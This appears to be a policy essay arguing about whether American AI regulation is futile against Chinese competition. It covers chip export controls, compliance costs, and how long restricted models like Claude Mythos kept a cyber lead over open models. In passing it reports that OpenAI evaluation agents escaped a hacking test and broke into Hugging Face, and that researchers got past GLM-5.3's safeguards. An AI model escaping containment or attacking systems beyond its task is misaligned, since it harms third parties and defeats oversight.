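Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's output.

Memory is the tightest constraint. Half of those 1.5 million chips use slower memory. Another 430,000 rely on leftover stockpiled Samsung memory and memory that Huawei smuggled in during 2025. Chinese factories make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory.

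Analysts disagree about whether processors are a bottleneck too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will have more than enough capacity to make them. The Institute for Progress is more doubtful, citing estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's processors are usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. SMIC also cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei compensates by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, and it plans to stack circuits vertically from 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

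These newer estimates are more favorable to China than the ones behind the Institute's scenarios. If other Chinese designers again add half as much as Huawei, Epoch's figures lower the ratio without smuggling from 31 to about 21. Chinese chips are also closer to American ones in performance when running models than when training them. At Epoch's assumed prices, Huawei's newest chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as a B300, though Huawei can make only a few.

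### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. Chinese developers clearly preferred foreign hardware while they could get it. Over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The controls have almost certainly given Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for. Chan, who testified to Moolenaar's committee in April 2026, described an aggressive Chinese drive to localise nearly every part of the industry.

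But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. It lacks memory and chipmaking tools, and American and allied controls restrict both. Chinese regulators also turned away the H20 when Washington was willing to license it, which suggests that they will reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls that also cover chipmaking tools. It is also stronger over 15 years than over five. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

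*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, suggests that a shortage of chips may also have made Chinese engineers more inventive. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, arguing that American researchers are already looking for efficiency gains as hard as they can and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He adds that anyone who thinks a chip shortage helps a country's developers should welcome safety rules that make training more expensive.

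The controls have drawbacks even if they work. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown, and cites China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and critical minerals. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

How much is worth giving up for export controls depends partly on how soon decisive AI systems might arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes the market-share case for looser controls if such systems are far off. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts", but he has written that the right policy depends heavily on how near superintelligence is.

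### Export controls as evidence about American rules

Export controls are a form of American regulation, so their effect bears directly on the argument that such regulation is futile. Before the controls began, China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue. The Institute projects that with sales at that share, the United States would gain three to four times as much new compute as China. With leaky controls, it would gain 11 to 12 times as much. On those projections, the controls leave China with about a third of the new compute it would otherwise get. That is a large effect, given that the agency responsible for the controls has only about $50 million a year to enforce those on chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

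The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, yet the best public Chinese models have usually been about six months behind. Anthropic, which supports the controls, calls them "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation. That explanation is plausible, but it means that withholding chips by itself has not produced a long lead in models. Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls. The chip shortage probably has more effect on how many copies of a model China can run, which comparisons of the best models don't measure.

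A safety law does not constrain Chinese developers the way export controls do. BIS can restrict a chip in Malaysia because American companies designed it, whereas SB 53 gives California no power over DeepSeek. The controls therefore show that American rules can matter, but they do not refute the narrower claim that a rule on American developers does not bind Chinese ones. The controls' worst failures came mostly from American decisions rather than Chinese ingenuity. Washington wrote the 2022 rule in a way that permitted the H800, and it left remote rental of chips largely unrestricted for four years.

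## What a national rule can achieve when other countries have the technology

California cannot make DeepSeek publish a safety plan. How much this matters depends on the harm, so a fair test of the argument that American regulation is futile has to consider each harm separately.

A rule is irrelevant to a harm if the harm would be just as likely and as large without it. By this definition, a rule that prevents a third of the damage is relevant, and so is one that delays an attack until defences improve. A relevant rule may still do more harm than good, but the futility argument is the stronger claim that the rule changes nothing.

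| Harm | What an American rule could do | What foreign development does to the rule's effect |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool discriminates | Hold the employer or the vendor liable | Leaves it intact |
| A chatbot harms a child in America | Bind whoever offers the chatbot to Americans | Leaves most of it intact |
| An American laboratory loses control of a model | Require testing and containment | Leaves it intact |
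| A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Restrict access to the most capable models | Limits it to the months before open models catch up |
| Someone uses a model to make a pathogen | Restrict access to models and screen orders for DNA | Puts a time limit on the access rule, but screening keeps working |
| The Chinese military uses AI | Impose safety duties on American developers | Removes nearly all of it |
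| Some developer's system escapes and does worldwide damage | Require testing, or ban such systems | Leaves the cut in American risk, but Chinese risk remains |

### Harms inside the United States

Older job applicants are suing Workday, an American software company, over screening software that they say rejected them because of their age. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, go forward on behalf of applicants across the country. They are suing under a 1967 law against age discrimination that applies whatever software does the screening, so they would have the same claim if Workday rebuilt its product on Qwen, a Chinese model.

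Chatbots for children are a slightly harder case. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A Chinese company that offers such a chatbot to Californians has the same duty, though the state would find it harder to sue. The law doesn't protect a teenager who runs an open-weight model at home, but most children use an app that a company operates, so most of the protection remains.

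An accident at an American laboratory doesn't depend on Chinese progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stricter containment might have prevented the break-in, and no model from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot would have caused it instead. Competition could lead a laboratory to rush its tests, but a rule that binds every American laboratory at least removes the pressure they put on one another. Foreign models can even help after an accident. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

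### Chinese military use and a global loss of control

The futility argument is right about the Chinese armed forces, because a Californian or federal testing law has almost no effect on what they do with Chinese models. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's open-weight Llama. A rule against publishing American weights would have inconvenienced them then, but today they can use Qwen or Kimi, though chip controls still matter. But hardly anyone proposes a law like SB 53 to defend against a foreign army, so its failure to restrain one is a weak objection to it.

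A worldwide loss of control is different because any developer could cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period there is a 6% chance that an American developer causes such a disaster and an independent 4% chance that a Chinese developer does. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.8%. A rule that halves the American risk would lower the total to 6.9%, a fall of nearly a third, even if no Chinese company changed anything.

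The rule would be irrelevant only if the risk of a Chinese developer causing the disaster were close to 100%. The lost-lead argument is stronger, since a rule that hurried Chinese developers or put less careful ones in the lead could raise that risk. In this example, the risk would have to rise from 4% to about 7% before the rule did net harm.

### What a head start is worth

For cyberattacks and biological attacks, foreign progress limits how long an American rule can help. If an American model is the first to gain a dangerous ability and a rule restricts it to vetted users, attackers have to steal it, get around the restrictions or wait until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. So far, that wait has been between four and 12 months. Meanwhile, defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would use it to exploit.

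How much defenders can repair depends on their speed and the length of the head start. Suppose the model can find a fixed set of serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair either 10% or 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

| Head start | Share repaired at 10% a month | Share repaired at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 59% |
| 6 months | 47% | 74% |
| 12 months | 72% | 93% |

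Doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the head start. The example is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep writing and the old ones that this model missed but later models will find.

Defenders can repair a lot of software in four months. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users can install it first. The whole cycle takes about two months, so defenders could complete two in four months. Some users are much slower. A critic of open releases told The Next Web that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

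Biological defences generally take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine received American emergency authorisation 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a record. Six months would therefore be too short for a new vaccine, but it might be enough to get gene-synthesis companies to start checking their orders. California now requires such checks, and Abiri counts such screening among the safeguards that deregulation would sacrifice. Screening also remains useful after open models catch up, because an attacker with good instructions may still need to buy DNA. Its main weakness is that the attacker can look for a supplier in a place that doesn't require screening.

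### When open models caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of a head start so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. No law required the restriction, but it is still evidence of what restricting access can achieve, whoever imposes it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It added about 150 organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many others to have similar models within six to 12 months, SC Magazine UK reported.

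Some people almost immediately thought the restriction was pointless. In late June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the American, British and allied cybersecurity agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities out of malicious hands. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 ten days earlier. But GLM-5.2 was not as good as Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

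Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on tests of individual skills. On simulated attacks with many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. This is a good answer to Uren's point, because defenders need time to harden systems and a restriction gives them some.

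The next Chinese model came much closer. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly better than Claude Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor. It did worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54% against 78% for Mythos 5.

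Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 ended the head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, although it completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that would match it with models from before Mythos Preview's launch.

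Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi never refused a task and that each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the result doesn't mean that either model could break into a well-defended company.

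Defenders therefore had a head start of a little under five months if GLM-5.3 was good enough, or about seven months if it was not. Both figures are at or below the short end of Anthropic's forecast.

### What defenders had fixed by then

Large companies used the time well. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches in one release.

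Open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers, fared much worse. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

The number of repairs barely grew after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws on 8 September, soon after the release, and 217 on 2 November, according to VulnCheck, a security company. Over the same eight weeks, the number of suspected flaws on the ledger rose from about 26,000 to 38,000. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure.

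That judgement is too harsh on the programme as a whole. The ledger covers only open-source software (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Glasswing*), so it omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. It is also incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. But the security expert Bruce Schneier fairly complains that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust it while withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

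Too few people were available to check and repair what the model found. A similar pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted only six, all as minor flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine. At that pace, several more months would have helped little, and money for maintainers would probably have helped more.

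Repairs can also help attackers. When Mozilla publishes a fix before users receive the update, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that were public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out. For each version, the model built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer, within 48 hours and for about $1,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 of computing. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which may still be too slow. It is safer to repair flaws before open models catch up, so the early months of a head start are especially valuable.

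It is harder to say whether the restriction prevented much damage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month without a disaster. "Black October" followed, with a run of critical flaws in widely used software and a rise in reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or that defenders reached them first.

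Small open models could also spot some of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased, The Decoder reported, although most of them failed to recognise when the code had been fixed. Mythos Preview's larger advance was in building attacks, according to Epoch AI, which puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. Restricting access was therefore more useful against attacks than against the discovery of flaws.

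Another head start has already begun. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to breach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Some security flaws will take longer than that to fix. AI companies have found weaknesses in encryption systems now in use, and on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, Martin reported. Replacing an encryption standard usually takes years, so a delay of several months would cover only the start of that work.

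### Rules that reach across the border

A country can make foreign companies follow its rules by making compliance a condition of selling in its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Companies that sell in Europe often follow European rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making two products. The political scientist David Vogel calls a similar pattern the California effect. Carmakers met California's strict emission standards because they wanted its customers, and other states then copied the standards. Both effects depend on a large market and on a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different regions.

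Training a frontier model is very hard to split between jurisdictions. No company wants to train one model for California and another for Texas, so a duty to test a model before release protects people everywhere the company sells it. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a child might protect only children in the country that passes it, because the company can easily change the app's settings just for users there.

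The evidence from AI is mixed. New York adopted California's thresholds for frontier models, which is the California effect inside the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, OpenAI got the ban lifted within about a month by adding privacy information and an age check, though the age check was only for Italian users. Meta refused to sign the European code and had earlier withheld some Llama models from Europe. Competition can also put pressure on regulators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of its AI rules, partly out of concern for European competitiveness.

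An American rule of this kind would have less power over Chinese companies that publish their weights. Moonshot earns little or nothing when an American downloads Kimi and runs it privately, so it wouldn't lose much by ignoring the rule. Washington could ban the models outright, but a ban would be hard to police and would need a government willing to enforce it. After the Supreme Court upheld the law that ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or leave, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

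Companies that host the models are easier to regulate. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a home graphics card can hold, so most people who want the full model have to rent access to it. Epoch's researchers asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through such services, and no provider refused. Congress could require American hosts to watch for attacks like these, whoever built the model. A serious criminal group could buy its own server or use a foreign host, but many less capable attackers would find that difficult. According to The Next Web, even the federal government's voluntary testing currently leaves out open models.

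Washington can also restrict services that American companies sell abroad, as it now does with remote access to chips. Martin reported that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Such an order can extend defenders' head start over foreign attackers, but it also shuts out foreign defenders. Many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software live outside the United States, and American companies depend on their repairs.

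### Whether companies and researchers would leave

A company that moves its headquarters must still follow the rules on what it may sell in the place it left. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, for example, but California's rules still cover what it sells to Californians. Some opponents of regulation say strict rules would drive developers abroad, but leaving the United States is much harder than leaving one state.

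The best-known threat to leave over AI rules was not carried out. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI signed the European code two years later. Abiri goes further and says that investment flows towards regulated markets. California was still home to most of the leading private AI companies a year after the governor signed SB 53, but most of them were there already and the law is light, so this is better evidence that light laws don't drive companies out than that they attract them. People who decide not to found a company in a strictly regulated place are also much harder to count than companies that leave.

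A frontier developer that left the United States would need to find compute, money and customers elsewhere. Most of the world's AI compute is in America. A company could move its staff to Singapore and keep renting that compute, but American law would still apply to the data centres. Most of the money is also American. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, against $9 billion in China and less than $5 billion in Britain. If the rule covered every model on sale in the United States, the company could escape it only by giving up its American customers.

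China would be an especially poor refuge, because the company would lose legal access to the best American chips and come under Chinese AI rules. Individual researchers can move more easily, and many Chinese-born ones have good offers in China. But a duty to publish safety plans is unlikely to determine whether they leave, since visa rules affect their lives far more directly.

A ban would be different, because a company whose whole purpose is to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to leave a country that forbade it, and some foreign government might welcome it. American law could still restrict the company abroad. The October 2022 export controls barred American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and Congress could write a similar clause for superintelligence. Washington could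 also make compliance with the ban a condition of every chip licence, so a laboratory that refused to comply would probably have to compete for Huawei's scarce chips.

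## How much regulation slows AI development

The best public Chinese models have usually been about six months behind American ones, so a rule would eliminate the American lead only if it delayed American companies by about that long. Disclosure and testing laws like California's SB 53 probably delay them by days or weeks. A halt on training could eliminate most of the lead.

### The cost of disclosure and testing

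The best-known estimate is Scott Alexander's, in Astral Codex Ten. He priced the tests that the California and New York laws and a proposed federal law call for, such as a test of whether a model can hack critical infrastructure. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

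People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to include outside audits and checks on chip locations. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold compute advantage over China shrinks to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander's figure for GPT-6 looks too high for a single training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the whole year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Those budgets also pay for serving customers and running experiments. If a final training run costs $2.5 billion, the tests alone would add 1%, and the companies' all-in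 figure could be nearer 10%. The estimate is therefore worth redoing with much higher costs.

A rule's cost can be converted into a delay because the compute that developers use to train frontier models grows so fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports five-fold growth a year since 2020. If a rule raises costs by a fraction *c*, a company with a given budget falls behind by ln(1 + *c*) / ln 5 years, the time normal growth takes to make up the difference.

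| Increase in training cost | A tenfold advantage becomes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99-fold | 5 hours |
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 4.5 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 22 days |
| 20% | 8.3-fold | 41 days |
| 100% | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

A company that always pays 2% more stays four or five days late instead of falling further behind each year. Even if the true figure is ten times Alexander's 2%, the delay uses up less than a quarter of a six-month lead.

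### Waiting, legal risk and stricter laws

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft of Europe's AI Act would have cost the developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a €2 billion investment. For a model a hundred times smaller, the share was 1.34%, because compliance costs rise much more slowly than training costs. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to favor a low estimate, but it raised the estimate by assuming San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. Compliance cost is a poor measure of rules that make a company wait, however, because it doesn't capture the delay.

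The same analysis assumes that a small team spends more than five months evaluating the largest model. If a law required the team to finish before release, and the company could neither start early nor hire more people, €1.4 million of work would delay the model by almost as long as China lags behind the US. In practice, companies test models during training and keep working on the next one. A waiting period can still reduce a lead far more than the cost of the tests would, but SB 53 doesn't impose one.

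The paperwork is modest even by a critic's estimate. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early draft of New York's RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest figure is about a year and a half of one person's time. Rinehart reasonably takes the wide range as a sign that the real cost is unpredictable. Some of the work would also fall on safety researchers, who are scarce, so their salaries understate the loss. Still, a few thousand hours at each company seem unlikely to change which country leads.

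Legal risk varies much more between laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of 10% to 30% of the cost of the compute used in training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $2.5 billion of compute, the fine would have been $250 million to $750 million. A company facing such a fine might delay releasing a safe model until its lawyers were comfortable with the risk.

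The current laws are cheap to comply with partly because legislators dropped the expensive ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that required what companies already did became law. California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them, but Illinois kept it in SB 315. Pressure for more regulation is growing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom's own remark that it "does a little, not enough".

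California legislators introduced several much stricter bills on 7 December 2026. SB 27 would limit the compute that companies devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27, acknowledges that it could seriously slow progress, and says this is its purpose. Alexander's 2% figure doesn't apply to such a law. A limit that halved companies' research compute would set them back about five months, by the same arithmetic as a doubling of costs.

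Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training, together roughly doubling it, could change the outcome of a close race. This is the most plausible way for ordinary regulation to erase the American lead, but it would take many more rules than legislators have passed, each much more expensive than current ones seem to be.

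### What developers say about compliance

In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025), Anthropic says that much of its plan for complying with SB 53 reflects practices it has followed for years, and that the law formalises what responsible laboratories already do voluntarily. Anthropic had endorsed the law, so it had a reason to make compliance sound easy.

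OpenAI's behaviour is perhaps better evidence, since it warned in 2025 that state laws could undermine American leadership. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI had an interest in replacing many sets of rules with one, but it is unlikely to have proposed these particular rules for the whole country if it thought they would give China the lead.

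If companies would do the work anyway, the law adds almost no burden, but it also makes little immediate difference to safety. Anthropic argues that the law still helps because it prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies. The law would then become a real burden, because companies would be doing tests they would rather skip.

European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, and companies disagree about them. Microsoft and Mistral, like OpenAI, agreed to follow the European code of practice. Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*). The law firm Perkins Coie lists the reasons for refusing as legal uncertainty, duties that went beyond the act, and the risk of stifling innovation. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought that big companies could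 mostly meet even the most intensive requirements of an earlier draft of the code (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). These statements can show that compliance is bearable, but not how many days it takes, because none of them includes a figure.

### A six-month halt in the United States alone

Suppose Congress banned American companies from training frontier models for six months, and Chinese companies, seven months behind, carried on as before. By simple subtraction, the American lead would shrink to one month, which is too small to measure reliably. American companies would also have forgone about 2.2-fold growth in training compute.

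The lag varies a lot around its average. Chinese models have since matched ten American models that set records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and February 2026. Five of the ten led by more than six months, two by about six months, and three by less. A six-month delay would therefore have erased or reversed the lead in about half of these cases.

The time lost would depend on what the halt covered. If it stopped only large training runs, companies could still test ideas in small experiments, improve their products and build data centres. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so those due to open during the halt would probably open anyway. Companies would then restart with more chips and better methods, and make up some of the lost time. If the halt also stopped research, or if investors cancelled data centres because they expected Congress to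 extend it, the loss could easily exceed six months.

The effect of a halt would also depend on whether Chinese companies can advance without American models to learn from. For about the first seven months, the halt would not slow them much, because they would still be catching up to existing American models, which they could study and distil. After that, if they had been relying on American work, they would slow down near the point where the Americans had stopped, and the lead would grow again once American training resumed. If they could find the next advance themselves, the lead would stay at about a month.

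Two other factors could shift the result by a few months. American companies seem to have unreleased models that are well ahead of their public ones, which would make their starting lead longer. But the halt would leave many American chips idle, and their owners would want to rent them out. Export controls would have to keep Chinese developers from renting them.

A halt like this could therefore end the US lead, while a disclosure law almost certainly could not. This calculation assumes that Beijing would not restrain its own AI development in response.

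### China's own AI rules

In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that China has had the world's most extensive AI regulations for the past four years. In that time, Chinese companies went from what some experts considered years behind American companies to months behind.

China began regulating AI in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, then restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Its most important rule, from 2023, covers generative AI for the public. A developer must register its model with the government and test it before release. In these tests, the model answers thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90% of its answers must be "correct". The developer must screen its training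 data in a similar way. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users and job losses.

These rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses. SB 53 imposes no comparable requirements.

Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused China to catch up. He gives more weight to capital, researchers and compute, and says these also explain how American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year. China might have caught up sooner without the rules, but this can't be tested. Chinese companies were also following a path that others had shown to be possible, and waiting a few months for approval is probably easier for a follower than for a leader.

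The comparison is also limited because China's 2023 regulation was mainly meant to keep chatbots from producing content that the Communist Party forbids. A developer can do much of this after training, by filtering answers, without making the model worse at mathematics or programming. The rule governs release to the public, so researchers can keep working while they wait to release a model. A limit on research compute or dangerous abilities would interfere with development much more directly.

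Chinese officials can also adjust enforcement to suit national goals. Beijing writes narrow rules quickly and leaves many details to technical standards, which companies help to shape. Sheehan reports that enforcement became more streamlined and reasonable as regulators learned about the technology. Critics of American rules can reply that a government that wants DeepSeek to succeed can speed up its approval, while an American company faces many state governments and courts that don't share that goal. This is a good argument for clear rules and expert regulators, and Sheehan makes a similar one. But it implies that the design of a rule matters more than whether a country regulates at all, so it doesn't support the general claim that regulating AI means losing to China.

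### Evidence from privacy and pollution rules

The strongest evidence that regulation can hurt innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. In an early estimate by Jia, Jin and Wagman, European technology start-ups made about 18% fewer investment deals than they would have without the law and raised about 40% less per deal. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg) found that soon after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

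The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* uses findings like these to warn American states against AI rules. The warning is reasonable for a broad law like GDPR, which covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including start-ups without a lawyer. But SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and a company the size of OpenAI can absorb a fixed cost that would close a small app developer.

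Supporters of regulation often cite the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that the gains can partly or fully repay the cost of compliance. Abiri uses this literature to argue that regulation need not hold AI companies back. He also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

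Tests of the hypothesis support its modest form much better than its ambitious one. In *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven rich countries and found that stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, but the gains did not cover the full cost. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) estimated that American air-quality rules had lowered productivity at polluting factories by about 4.8%. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) estimated that French labour rules for companies with 50 or more employees reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%.

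None of these studies measures frontier AI, and safety research has little in common with cleaning up a factory. They suggest that most regulation has some cost, usually a few per cent, and that an ill-suited law can do much more damage to small companies. A 5% loss would be well worth avoiding, but by the earlier calculation, a 5% rise in training costs would delay a frontier developer by only 11 days.

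### Rules on uses, permits and electricity

Rules on how AI is used can slow a country's adoption of AI more than rules on developers slow its research, because far more organisations have to comply. A frontier developer pays once to test a model that millions of people use. Under a rule on uses, each employer, hospital or lender may need its own assessment, records and legal advice, and some will decide not to use AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such rules are often more onerous than rules on models and can hold back development too, since developers earn less when they have fewer customers.

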